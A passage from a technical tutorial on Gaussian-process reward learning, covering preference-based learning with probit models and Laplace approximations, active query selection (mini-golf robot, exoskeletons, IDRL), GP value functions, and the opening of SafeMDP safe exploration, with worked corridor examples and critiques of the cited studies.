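GPIRL has to solve for V in every state in every round, which is impossible for a robot arm with many joints. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, kept the Gaussian process, the position noise and the hyperprior, but replaced the exact likelihood with a local approximation. Let g be the gradient of the total reward with respect to the d numbers that describe the demonstrated actions, and H the matrix of second derivatives. The approximate log likelihood is

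½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

The likelihood of a demonstration is high when small changes to the demonstrated path would sharply lower the total reward. The method never considers distant alternatives, so it can still learn from a driver who takes every turn well on a poorly chosen route. But it learns less from demonstrators who did choose the best route. It also requires features that change smoothly, which excludes the yes-or-no features of object world.

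The researchers compared the Gaussian process with a linear version of their method on a simulated two-link arm. When the features were just the position of the arm's tip, only the Gaussian process learned the reward. When the features were 25 bump-shaped functions that could add up to the true reward, both methods succeeded. In a navigation task with the same kind of features, the Gaussian process needed more examples than the linear version because its prior is more flexible.

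The researchers also recorded sixteen 13-second examples of human driving in three styles. There was no true reward, so they compared the learned driving with held-out human demonstrations. Time behind or in front of another car means time spent within two car lengths of it.

| Style | Speed, learned and human (km/h) | Time behind, learned and human (s) | Time in front, learned and human (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
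| Aggressive | 158.1, 158.2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 12.5, 16.7 |
| Evasive | 150.1, 149.5 | 7.2, 4.5 | 3.7, 2.8 |
| Tailgating | 97.5, 115.3 | 111.0, 99.5 | 0.0, 7.0 |

The learned rewards clearly separate the three styles, although the learned tailgater is 18 km/h slower than the human one and never gets in front of another car. Much of this separation came from the features, which included smooth bumps around the front, back and sides of the other cars. The designers had therefore already decided that a driver's position relative to nearby cars mattered more than the position on the road.

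## Learning rewards from comparisons in a robot mini-golf study

A robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by hand, so people often cannot demonstrate what they want it to do. Even when they can, the demonstration may not show what they want. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Rating a movement with a number is also difficult, but most people can watch two movements and pick the better one. Bıyık and colleagues used such choices to teach a robot a variant of mini-golf.

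### The probability of a choice

The model comes from Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Every option has a hidden reward, and these rewards have a Gaussian process prior. A person who compares options A and B perceives each reward with an independent Gaussian error of variance σ² and picks the option that seems better. The difference between the two errors has variance 2σ², so the probability of choosing A is

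Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / (√2 σ) )

This is the probit model, which Qiao and Beling applied to the values of actions. With σ = 0.5, the person picks the better option 56% of the time if the rewards differ by 0.1, and 92% of the time if they differ by 1.

Suppose somebody compares cells 0 and 1 of the corridor and prefers cell 1. Under the usual prior, the difference δ = r(1) − r(0) is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.79. Bayes' rule multiplies this bell curve by the probability of the answer, Φ(δ/0.71), an S-shaped function that shrinks the left side of the curve and leaves most of the right side alone, so the product is lopsided. A noisy numerical reading would have multiplied the prior by a second bell curve, which would have produced another bell curve.

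*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) explains that the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process. Researchers can sample from it directly, but many replace it with an ordinary Gaussian process.

### The Laplace approximation, step by step

The Laplace approximation uses the Gaussian that has the same peak as the true posterior and the same curvature at the peak.

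To find the peak in the corridor, we maximise the logarithm of the posterior, which apart from a constant is

log Φ(δ/0.71) − δ² / (2 · 0.79)

The first term is larger when the difference is large, and the second when it is small. Their sum peaks at δ = 0.47. The negative second derivative measures how sharply the curve bends there. The prior contributes 1/0.79, or 1.27, and the person's answer contributes 0.93, for a total of 2.20. The approximating Gaussian therefore has mean 0.47 and variance 1/2.20, or 0.45.

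Under this Gaussian, the probability that the person would choose cell 1 again is Φ(0.47/√(0.45 + 2σ²)), or 69%. The exact posterior, with mean 0.55 and variance 0.48, gives 71%. The approximation is slightly low because it is centred on the skewed posterior's peak, which lies below its mean.

With many comparisons, let f be the list of rewards of all the options that appear in them, and K their covariance matrix. The quantity to maximise is

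Σₖ log Φ(zₖ) − ½ fᵀK⁻¹f

where zₖ is the reward of the chosen option in comparison k minus that of the rejected one, divided by √2σ. Chu and Ghahramani prove that this problem is convex, like Qiao and Beling's. If f̂ is the peak and W is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log likelihood there, the posterior covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹. The predicted reward of a new option s is c(s)ᵀK⁻¹f̂, the same sum of bumps as in regression, with f̂ in place of observed rewards.

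In the corridor, the most probable rewards are −0.24 at cell 0 and 0.24 at cell 1. The prediction at cell 2 is 0.28, so the smooth kernel makes a cell that nobody has considered look best, as it did beside the cliff.

Unlike in regression with fixed hyperparameters, the error bars depend on the person's answers. A comparison adds almost nothing to W if the fitted rewards made the person's choice nearly certain. If the person chose the option with a much lower fitted reward, the contribution approaches 1/(2σ²), as much as a numerical measurement of the difference would add.

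Chu and Ghahramani also use the approximation to estimate the marginal likelihood, which they maximise to set the noise level and the length scales. Each feature can have its own length scale. Computation grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, so asking about the same options again adds little work.

### Fixing the zero point

Like demonstrations, comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards, and a prior with mean 0 settles it only loosely.

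Bıyık and colleagues settle it exactly, by giving one reference point a reward of 0. Their kernel compares whole trajectories (a starting position and a sequence of actions), so the hidden function scores a course of action, as a return does, and not a single state. If x and x′ are the features of two trajectories and x̄ is the reference point, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ|x − x′|²) − exp(−θ|x − x̄|² − θ|x′ − x̄|²)

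where θ equals 1/(2ℓ²). The first term is the squared exponential kernel with a signal variance of 1. The second term is the product of the covariances between each trajectory and the reference point.

This difference is a valid kernel, although subtracting one kernel from another does not generally give one. It is the posterior covariance of a Gaussian process after a single noise-free observation at x̄, and a posterior covariance is always positive semidefinite. In the corridor, with the reference point at cell 0 and ℓ = 1, the prior variances therefore equal those after the visit to cell 0.

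Fixing the reward at 0 at a reference point x̄ changes the prior over reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues argue that it adds no assumption, because any reward function can be shifted to pass through 0 there without changing a preference, but this is true only of each function taken separately. With cell 0 as the reference point, the difference between the rewards at cells 1 and 2 has a prior variance of 0.79 under the ordinary kernel and 0.56 under the anchored one, because knowing the reward at cell 0 gives information about nearby rewards. After the person prefers cell 1 to cell 0, the estimated difference between those cells is 0.42 under the anchored kernel and 0.47 under the ordinary one. The effect fades far from the reference point. A designer can avoid it altogether by subtracting the reward at x̄ from every other reward. If k₀ is the ordinary kernel, the resulting kernel is k₀(x,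 x′) − k₀(x, x̄) − k₀(x̄, x′) + k₀(x̄, x̄), which leaves the variance of every difference unchanged.

### Strong preferences or careful choices

The probability of choosing one shot over another depends only on the difference between their rewards divided by √2σ, so multiplying all the rewards and σ by 10 doesn't change any of the probabilities. If a person picks shot A over shot B nine times out of ten, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 1.8σ, whatever σ is. We can't tell from these choices whether the person cares a lot about the difference but chooses carelessly, or cares only slightly but judges precisely.

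*DT-PBO* (2025), which replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree but keeps the probit model, shows that the most probable rewards, measured in units of the prior's standard deviation, depend on the noise variance and the prior variance only through their ratio. The same algebra applies to a Gaussian process, so a designer can fix the signal variance at 1, as Bıyık and colleagues do, and adjust only σ. The learned reward is good enough for choosing the best shot, but a designer cannot subtract the cost of electricity from it, because comparisons between shots do not determine how many units of reward a kilowatt-hour is worth.

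### Choosing the next question

The answer to a question with two options contains at most one bit of information, and an answer that was easy to predict contains much less. Bıyık and colleagues therefore select each question by its expected information gain:

score = h(p̄) − average of h(p)

Here p is the probability that the person picks the first trajectory under a particular reward function, and p̄ is the average of p over the posterior. The function h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for a fair coin toss. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part that would remain even if one knew the reward function, because the person's choices are noisy. A question scores well if the answer is hard to predict from the data so far but easy for the person to give.

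The Laplace approximation makes the score quick to calculate. If the difference between the two rewards has posterior mean μ and variance g, then

p̄ = Φ( μ / √(2σ² + g) )

average of h(p) ≈ √( a / (a + 2g) ) · exp( −μ² / (a + 2g) ), with a = 2π ln(2) σ²

(The paper prints half this value for a, which does not match its own choice model. The argument below works with either.) The variance g is the square of the distance that the posterior covariance implies between the two trajectories. Before any data, with σ = 0.5 and the ordinary kernel, three possible questions about the corridor have these scores:

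| Cells compared | g | First term | Second term | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0 and 3 | 1.98 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The answer is equally unpredictable in all three cases. For cells 0 and 3, though, much of the uncertainty is about the rewards, which may well differ by a lot. When somebody compares a cell with itself, all the uncertainty comes from the person choosing at random. The two terms of the information gain then cancel, giving a score of zero, which is the worst possible because an information gain can't be negative. Bıyık and colleagues include the proof because an earlier family of methods could select this useless question.

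The rule values any knowledge about the reward function, including details that would never change the robot's policy.

### What the mini-golf players taught the robot

Bıyık and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, using two tasks. The first was driving near a car that cuts in, with four features such as speed and distance to the other car. In the second, a robot hit a falling capsule towards baskets, and the two features were how far the capsule flew and how often it flipped. The true rewards were random linear or quadratic functions of the features, and each experiment had five runs of up to 200 questions.

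When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than a linear model, whose accuracy varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process reached the same accuracy. Questions chosen by information gain led to faster learning than random questions, though this result depends on the test set. Most random trajectories are dull (the car creeps back and forth, or the robot misses the capsule), so the researchers chose a varied set of test trajectories. They warn that random questions can look as good or better on a test set full of dull trajectories.

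The user study used a Fetch robot (an arm on a wheeled base) and eight targets on the floor. Ten people aged 19 to 28 each gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the positions of the targets. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were the two features.

Each person answered 50 questions in shuffled order: 15 for each of three methods, and 5 random ones to test the predictions. The robot then played the best shot according to each learned reward, and the person rated it from 1 to 9. The table gives means and standard errors.

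| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, questions chosen by information gain | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear reward, questions chosen by information gain | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |

The linear model failed because its best shot always lies at a corner of the permitted range of speeds and angles. Its reward is w₁ · speed + w₂ · angle, plus a constant. If w₁ is positive, the best speed is the highest one allowed, whatever the angle, and if w₁ is negative, it is the lowest. The same holds for the angle, so no choice of weights can make a target in the middle the best one. The linear model also made the robot's questions worse, because it kept proposing shots near the boundary, some of which sent the ball outside the area with the targets.

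The linear model and the Gaussian process trained on randomly chosen questions predicted choices equally well, but their final shots got very different ratings. So accuracy on random pairs poorly predicts how good a model's top-ranked action will be.

The accuracy figures also come from only 50 answers, five from each of ten people. An accuracy of 0.74 therefore means 37 correct predictions, and 0.62 means 31. Bıyık and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant (p < 0.05), but it amounts to six answers. The ratings are stronger evidence because the gaps are larger and the ratings concern what the robot did.

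Fifteen questions were too few to guarantee finding the complete ranking. Eight targets can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and 15 answers can distinguish at most 32,768 of them, even if all are correct. To make a good final shot, however, the robot only had to find a target that the person liked.

The designers chose speed and angle as the features, which suited the kernel. Two shots with similar speeds and angles land close together and usually hit the same target, so shots that are similar under the kernel usually earn the same score. Adjacent targets could have scores of 2 and 9, so the length scale should be about the size of a target. Bıyık and colleagues do not report the θ or σ they used. They say that the method needs a small number of features and that somebody still has to design them.

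### Choices that fit no reward function

All of this assumes that a single reward function lies behind the choices. If a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can fit all three answers, because that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Under the probit model, at least one answer must then be a mistake. Suppose the three options are equally similar to one another and the person repeats the cycle 100 times. By symmetry, the most probable rewards are all equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance for every choice, even though the person answers each comparison the same way every time. More repetitions concentrate the posterior more tightly around equal rewards, so they don't correct the prediction.

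An alternative is to model the preference between two options directly, as a function q(A, B) that is positive when the person prefers A. If a reward function exists, q(A, B) is r(A) − r(B), and the covariance between two comparisons is

k(A, C) − k(A, D) − k(B, C) + k(B, D) for q(A, B) and q(C, D)

Benavoli describes a more general kernel for q. It guarantees that preferring A to B means not preferring B to A, but it allows cycles. Chau and colleagues used it as a Gaussian process prior in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022). One kernel of this kind is

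k(A, C) · k(B, D) − k(A, D) · k(B, C)

The general kernel is valid because it is the covariance of (g(A, B) − g(B, A))/√2, where g is a random function of two options with a product kernel. If the rewards of three options A, B and C are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the reward-based kernel gives q(A, B) and q(B, C) a covariance of −1, because r(B) appears in them with opposite signs. The general kernel gives them a covariance of 0. A model using it therefore learns each pair's preference separately, and a cycle is no harder to learn than a ranking.

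The drawback is that a planner then has no reward function to maximise, and when preferences form a cycle, no option is best. Benavoli adds that these models need a lot of data to learn that preferences are transitive when they are. He also lists other explanations for inconsistent choices that still assume a reward, such as differences too small to notice or several conflicting rewards in one person.

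The mini-golf study could not reveal such problems because every participant wrote down a consistent set of scores before answering any questions, whereas people judging how a machine feels on their legs have no such list to work from.

### Exoskeletons and simulated passengers in 2026

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, applied the anchored kernel to a motorised hip exoskeleton. Six numbers describe how the motor's torque rises and falls during a step. The wearer tries two settings of these numbers and picks one. If the wearer has no preference, they record one vote for each setting.

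The researchers fixed θ at 0.1 and σ at 0.1 beforehand. A θ of 0.1 is a length scale of 2.2, but how strongly it correlates two settings depends on the units. If all six numbers run from 0 to 1, the two most different settings have a correlation of 0.55 under the ordinary part of the kernel. If timing is measured as a percentage of a step, two settings whose peaks are ten percentage points apart are practically independent.

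Liu and colleagues wanted to find the best setting rather than learn the whole reward function, so their method selects two settings with a high sum of predicted reward and an uncertainty bonus, instead of choosing questions by information gain. The bonus shrinks over time. After 20 comparisons, the five participants preferred the resulting setting to a random one in 90.7% of trials. A random setting is a fairly weak baseline, although the researchers kept it within a sensible range.

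Participants also used less energy, although the method did not optimise for this. On a treadmill, their metabolic rate was 14.5 to 15.4% lower than with the device switched off. Carrying the 3.8 kg device takes effort, so the saving compared with walking without it was smaller, at 8.6 to 13.0%, and on an outdoor route it was 4.5%. Only two or three people took part in these measurements.

A reward defined over one exoskeleton's motor settings is of little use for a different exoskeleton. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, therefore define the reward over measured outcomes for the person, such as energy use. A second model learns which outcomes each setting produces. The reward has a squared exponential kernel with a length scale fixed at 0.65, on outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. They use a logistic curve instead of Φ, together with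 the Laplace approximation, and learn from the data how sharply choices depend on differences in reward.

So far they have tested this only on simulated people. With eight outcomes, they counted how many questions it took to predict 90% of choices correctly:

| How the program chose its questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| By information gain about the reward | 563 |
| By the expected effect on both models near undecided comparisons | 413 |

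At two minutes per question, 413 questions would take nearly 14 hours. However, the test included many pairs with almost equal rewards, and about 50 questions were enough for pairs that differed more clearly. Choosing questions by information gain stopped helping as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it did worse than choosing them at random. A linear reward never reached 90%.

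The fixed length scale was a favourable choice because the simulated people's true length scales lay between 0.5 and 0.8. Park and Collins checked this by simulating people whose reward functions came from three other families. After 1,000 questions, the error was between 6.4% and 7.7% for all four families. Leaving out an outcome that people cared about was far more harmful than including an irrelevant one.

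Numerical data can also reduce the number of questions. Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, tuned five weights in the planner of a self-driving car for a simulated passenger. They first fitted a Gaussian process to 100 numerical scores, which measured how closely the car's driving resembled that of a range of human drivers. A second Gaussian process learned from comparisons how this passenger's preferences differed from the general pattern. The first model acts like an informed prior mean for the second, but has its own uncertainty. Theiner and colleagues gave the hyperparameters a prior and sampled them, instead of fixing them as Liu and colleagues did.

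With comparisons alone, the method needed 10 to 15 questions to find settings as good as those the combined models recommended before asking any. The passenger was a model of one real driver, so the general pattern was a good starting point. If a passenger wanted something that no driver in the data wants, the second process would have to correct the first, and the advantage would probably be smaller.

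## From rewards to returns and which states to ask about

The mini-golf robot learned a score for each whole shot. For a task with many steps, a designer can instead put the Gaussian process on the rewards of single states and calculate what it implies about whole policies. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, by David Lindner and four colleagues, uses this calculation to decide which questions to ask a human expert. Their method, IDRL, picks questions that help find a good policy, even if the rewards of many states stay uncertain.

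### What a prior over rewards implies about returns

The expected return of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards:

G = f₁ r(s₁) + f₂ r(s₂) + …

The weight fᵢ is the expected number of visits to state sᵢ, with later visits discounted. With γ = 0.9, a cell that a policy visits immediately and again two steps later has a weight of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The weights depend on the policy and the layout but not on the rewards, so a program can estimate them by running the policy many times and averaging the discounted visits.

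Under a Gaussian process, any weighted sum of rewards is Gaussian. A prior over rewards therefore implies a Gaussian prior over the return of every policy, and over the difference between any two. For policies with visits f and f′, let vᵢ = fᵢ − f′ᵢ. The difference in return is v₁r(s₁) + v₂r(s₂) + …, and its mean is the same sum with the expected rewards. To get the variance, subtract the mean, square the result and take the average. Each product of two deviations averages to a covariance, which leaves

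variance of G − G′ = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ vⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ)

After some data have arrived, the posterior covariances replace k. States that both policies visit equally often have vᵢ = 0 and drop out.

Suppose policy A collects the reward of cell 0 in the corridor and policy B that of cell 1, each once and without discounting. The difference between their returns has weights 1 and −1, so its variance is the square of the kernel distance between the two cells. This variance is 2 under an independent prior and about 0.79 under the squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1. Each return has a variance of 1 under both priors, but when the cells are similar the returns tend to differ less, so the choice between the policies matters less. For a policy that collects both cells, the correlation raises the variance of the return from 2 to 3.21.

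### How similarity changes the best question

Suppose the agent can ask for the exact reward of one cell and must choose the cell that best helps it tell whether A or B is better. For each cell, the table gives the variance that remains in the difference between A and B after the agent learns that reward.

| Cell in the question | Independent prior | Squared exponential, ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.56 |
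| 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.56 |

With independent rewards, only questions about cells 0 and 1 help. Under the squared exponential kernel, the best questions are about cells −1 and 2, which neither policy visits. The reward at cell −1 has a covariance of 0.61 with the reward at cell 0 and 0.14 with the reward at cell 1, a difference of 0.47. For the reward at cell 0, these covariances are 1 and 0.61, a difference of only 0.39, so asking about cell −1 gives more information about the difference between the rewards at cells 0 and 1.

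This makes the choice of kernel more important than in ordinary regression, because a wrong kernel also affects which data the agent collects. If the rewards are really unrelated, a question about cell −1 is wasted. With ℓ = 10, the variance of the difference is only 0.01 before any question, so the agent would have little reason to ask about these two cells.

### Questions about several states at once

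An expert may find it easier to rate a clip of behaviour than a single state. IDRL allows any question whose answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise:

y = c₁ r(s₁) + … + c_N r(s_N) + ε

A linear reward query is a question about a weighted sum of state rewards. A single weight of 1 gives the reward of one state, weights of 1 on every state in a clip give the clip's total reward, and weights of 1 and −1 on two states give the difference between their rewards.

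The posterior is still a Gaussian process because y is itself a sum of Gaussian variables, and so is jointly Gaussian with the rewards of any finite set of states. The covariance of y with r(s) is q(s) = Σⱼ cⱼ k(s, sⱼ), and its variance is Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) + σ². With a prior mean of zero, one answer gives

mean at s = q(s) y / Q

variance at s = k(s, s) − q(s)² / Q

Suppose the expert reports, without noise, that the rewards of cells 0 and 1 add up to 2. The model then predicts a reward of 1 for each of these cells and 0.46 for cell 2. But the variance of the difference between the rewards of cells 0 and 1 is still 0.79, because the sum of two rewards with equal variances is uncorrelated with their difference. The answer therefore improves the reward model but doesn't help choose between A and B.

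People usually answer a comparison with a choice rather than a number. The researchers code the choice between states a and b as y = 1 for a and y = −1 for b. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, they assume that the expert picks a with probability (1 + r(a) − r(b))/2. The average answer is then exactly r(a) − r(b), so they treat the choice as a measurement of this difference with Gaussian noise. This avoids the Laplace approximation used in the mini-golf study, but Gaussian noise with a constant variance fits the choices only roughly, because in their model the variance of y is 1 when the rewards are equal and 0 when they differ by 1.

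### Choosing two policies, then a question

IDRL first needs a short list of policies that might be the best. It draws a reward function at random from the posterior, computes the best policy for it, and repeats this, usually five times. This is Thompson sampling. The program then selects a question in two steps:

1. Find the two policies on the list whose difference in return has the largest variance.
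2. Find the question whose answer would leave the smallest variance in that difference.

The paper states the rule in terms of entropy and information gain, but ranking by variance gives the same choices because the entropy of a Gaussian, ½ log(2πe · variance), increases with its variance. The remaining variance does not depend on the expert's answer, so the program can evaluate every possible question before asking one. After the last question, it computes the best policy for the posterior mean.

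If three candidate policies in the corridor collect cells 0, 1 and 3 respectively, an independent prior gives the difference in return between any two of them a variance of 2. The squared exponential kernel gives 0.79 for cells 0 and 1, 1.73 for cells 1 and 3, and 1.98 for cells 0 and 3. IDRL would therefore start with the policies that collect cells 0 and 3.

A more direct rule would maximise information about which policy is best. The researchers rejected it because the program would have to track a distribution over all possible policies. The program would also use questions to distinguish policies with almost equal returns.

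They illustrate their rule with a robot that has four steps to collect food on a small grid with walls. The food is a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and how much the robot's owner likes each is unknown. Only two routes could be the best. Both include the cherry and leave out the pear, but one leads to the apple and the other to the corn. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes out the two returns and shows that the cherry's reward cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The robot therefore needs only two ratings, for the apple and the corn, while a method that learns all rewards equally well would need four.

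The saving depends on treating the foods as unrelated. If the kernel made cherries similar to apples but not to corn, a rating of the cherry would also be evidence about which route is better.

### Tests with Gaussian process rewards

A simulated expert answered all the questions, using a true reward function hidden from the agent. The main score was regret, the return lost compared with the best policy. Three of the environments were small:

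| Environment | What the agent faces | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 20 states in a row, with no choice of direction in the first 10 | Squared exponential, v = 4, ℓ = 3, distance in steps |
| Junction | 15 states, then a choice between two paths of 5 states | The same, with distance along the shortest path |
| Gridworld | 10 by 10 cells with walls and two objects of each of 10 types | 1 for the same type of object, otherwise 0 |

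The researchers chose these kernels and their hyperparameters by hand. The code for *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* includes the remaining settings in a configuration file for each experiment. In Chain, the researchers drew the true rewards from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, so the agent's smoothness assumption was correct. That assumption may not hold in real tasks.

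The Junction kernel, as printed, is not a valid covariance function because it can give a negative variance. Three states surround the fork, each one step from it and two steps from each other. Under the printed formula, the sum of their rewards minus three times the reward at the fork has a variance of −0.89. The squared exponential is valid for ordinary distances along a line or in a plane, but not for every distance along a branching path. Observation noise can hide this flaw in the calculations, so the flaw may not have affected the results.

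The comparison methods included choosing questions at random, choosing the question with the largest information gain about the reward, and expected improvement, which searches for the state with the highest reward. For a Gaussian process with equally noisy answers, the question with the largest information gain is the one whose answer is most uncertain. Another method, expected policy divergence, searches for answers that would change the current policy the most.

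IDRL found better policies with fewer questions in all three environments, averaged over 30 runs. Its reward model usually had a larger average error over the whole state space, as one would expect if it ignored irrelevant states. In Gridworld, these include objects behind walls the agent cannot get past. Junction misleads expected improvement because one path has a reward of 0.8 everywhere, while the other reaches 0.91 but averages only 0.62.

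In a driving simulation with comparisons between trajectories, IDRL was only slightly better than choosing questions by information gain about the reward. The gap was much larger in two tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where a swimming robot or a four-legged "ant" had to move along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. The expert rated clips of movement. The table shows regret after 20 questions, with standard errors.

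| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 ± 0.8 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 5 ± 1 |
| IDRL, updated once | 7.6 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 1 |

IDRL first asked about clips near the starting position and moved further along as the robot learned to move. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor, which the features probably made inefficient. Each cell had three of the 39 features, and all but the current cell's three were zero. A linear kernel on such features gives clips from different cells a covariance of 0, so an answer about a distant cell would reveal nothing about the robot's current one.

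A full run took about 40 hours, most of it spent computing the candidate policies, while the simpler methods took two or three hours. The extra time is reasonable if an expert's time is scarce and computing time is plentiful.

### Why the researchers added a neural network

For large tasks, and for rewards that they could not model with a Gaussian process, the researchers also trained a neural network on comparisons of clips. They treated its last layer as a Bayesian model with uncertain weights and applied the Laplace approximation. This makes the belief about rewards Gaussian again, so the two-step rule still works. The network learns the features that determine which states are similar, so the designer no longer chooses the kernel.

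They tested this version on eight standard MuJoCo tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each. On average over five runs, it learned good policies faster than methods that chose questions at random or by information gain about the reward. Results on individual tasks were mixed. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it did worse than random questions, even though this was the only task on which they had tuned their settings. Each run took about 80 hours, compared with 20 for the alternatives.

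*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives further evidence that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. In a navigation task, common methods often chose questions about movements the current policy would hardly ever make. Asking only about the agent's recent behaviour worked better, and on walking and running tasks performance fell when 20% or 50% of the questions were drawn from all its past behaviour. This rule needs much less computation than IDRL, but it is based only on the current policy and not on the others that might be best.

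Knowing the rewards of irrelevant states can still be useful. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of scientists who infer rewards to understand an animal's behaviour and may care about states that an agent has already learned to avoid. Those rewards also matter if somebody moves the wall in front of the pear. IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward for use in other environments, as its designers acknowledge. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up that problem with a method that next queries the version of the environment's dynamics estimated to have the most information left to gain.

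### Gaussian processes over values instead of rewards

An older line of work puts the Gaussian process directly on the value function V(s), the expected return from state s under a fixed policy. Engel, Mannor and Meir (2003), in *Bayes Meets Bellman*, introduced the approach, and Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005), in *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, extended it to random transitions. An agent cannot observe values directly, but it can observe the reward on the way from s to the next state s′:

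r(s) = V(s) − γV(s′) + noise

Each reward is thus a linear observation of two values, with weights 1 and −γ, and the posterior over values is a Gaussian process for the same reason as with linear reward queries. If γ = 0, values and expected rewards are the same, and the method becomes ordinary regression.

For larger γ, the kernel specifies which states have similar futures rather than similar immediate rewards. Two cells on either side of a wall can have the same reward but very different values if only one has a short route to the goal. Smooth values also do not imply smooth rewards. Suppose an agent always walks right, γ = 0.9, and V has the corridor's usual kernel. The implied rewards of neighbouring cells then have a correlation of only 0.11, and those of cells two steps apart have a correlation of −0.43.

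Values also change with the policy, so what an agent learns about V under one policy does not carry over directly to another. A belief about rewards stays valid when the policy changes. The agent only has to recalculate how often it visits each state, so IDRL can compare five policies using one posterior. But to calculate those visits, IDRL needs a simulator or an environment where the agent can easily practice. Engel and colleagues' method can learn values from the agent's own steps without a model of the environment.

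*Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron and colleagues, 2018) combines the two approaches. It puts a Gaussian prior on the weights of a linear reward and multiplies those weights by the features an agent is expected to collect by following a policy. This gives a joint Gaussian distribution over the values of all actions in all states. Suppose an agent instead ignores the correlations between these values and draws each one independently, from symmetric distributions with the same centre for every action in a state, then takes the action with the highest draw. The paper proves that the agent's chance of carrying out any particular sequence of L actions is at most 2⁻ᴸ. For a reward that requires 20 correct moves in a row, that is less than one in a million per attempt, however wide the distributions are.

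## Safe exploration of Martian terrain

A robot that learns about states by visiting them, rather than by asking an expert, can be destroyed by one bad visit. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced SafeMDP, an algorithm for an agent that must never enter a state whose safety value is below a threshold h. The agent does not know these values at first and learns them from noisy readings. The safety function is a constraint, because the agent must keep its value at or above h but gains nothing by raising it further. Turchetta and colleagues model this function exactly as one would model an unknown reward, using a Gaussian process with a kernel over states, and they write it as r(s).

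### A limit on how much the function can vary

Turchetta and colleagues judge the safety of a state before the agent visits it by assuming that states that are similar under the kernel have similar safety values. A Gaussian process prior still gives some probability to functions that drop steeply between two cells, so to guarantee safety they make a stronger assumption, that the true function has a bounded norm.

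The norm measures how much a function varies, by the standards of the kernel. Take a sum of bumps shaped like the kernel, with heights α₁, α₂, … centred on states s₁, s₂, …. Its squared norm is

Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ)

In the corridor, with ℓ = 1 and v = 1, a single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1. A function that falls from 1 at cell 0 to −1 at cell 3 has a norm of at least 1.42. If it falls that far between neighbouring cells, the norm is at least 2.25. A bound on the norm therefore limits how much a function can change, and it restricts sudden changes more than gradual ones.

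The bound also limits how much the safety values of any two states can differ. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) explain in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that the difference is at most the norm times the kernel distance between the states. Neighbouring cells are 0.89 apart by that measure, so if the norm is at most 2, their safety values differ by at most 1.77.

### Confidence intervals

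After each reading, SafeMDP calculates an interval for every state, which runs from √β standard deviations below the posterior mean to √β above it. The agent relies on the lower end. To make sure that all the intervals contain the true values at every iteration, with probability at least 1 − δ, the paper sets

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ)

Here B is the bound on the squared norm, t is the iteration and γₜ is the most information that t readings could give about the function. Both B and γₜ depend on the kernel.

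In the corridor, with a noise variance of 0.25 and δ = 0.01, these intervals are, from the start, more than 150 standard deviations wide in each direction. An agent that followed the formula would hardly ever leave its starting point.

### States the agent can enter and leave

The agent starts in a small set of states that somebody already knows to be safe. A new state joins the set if it passes three tests:

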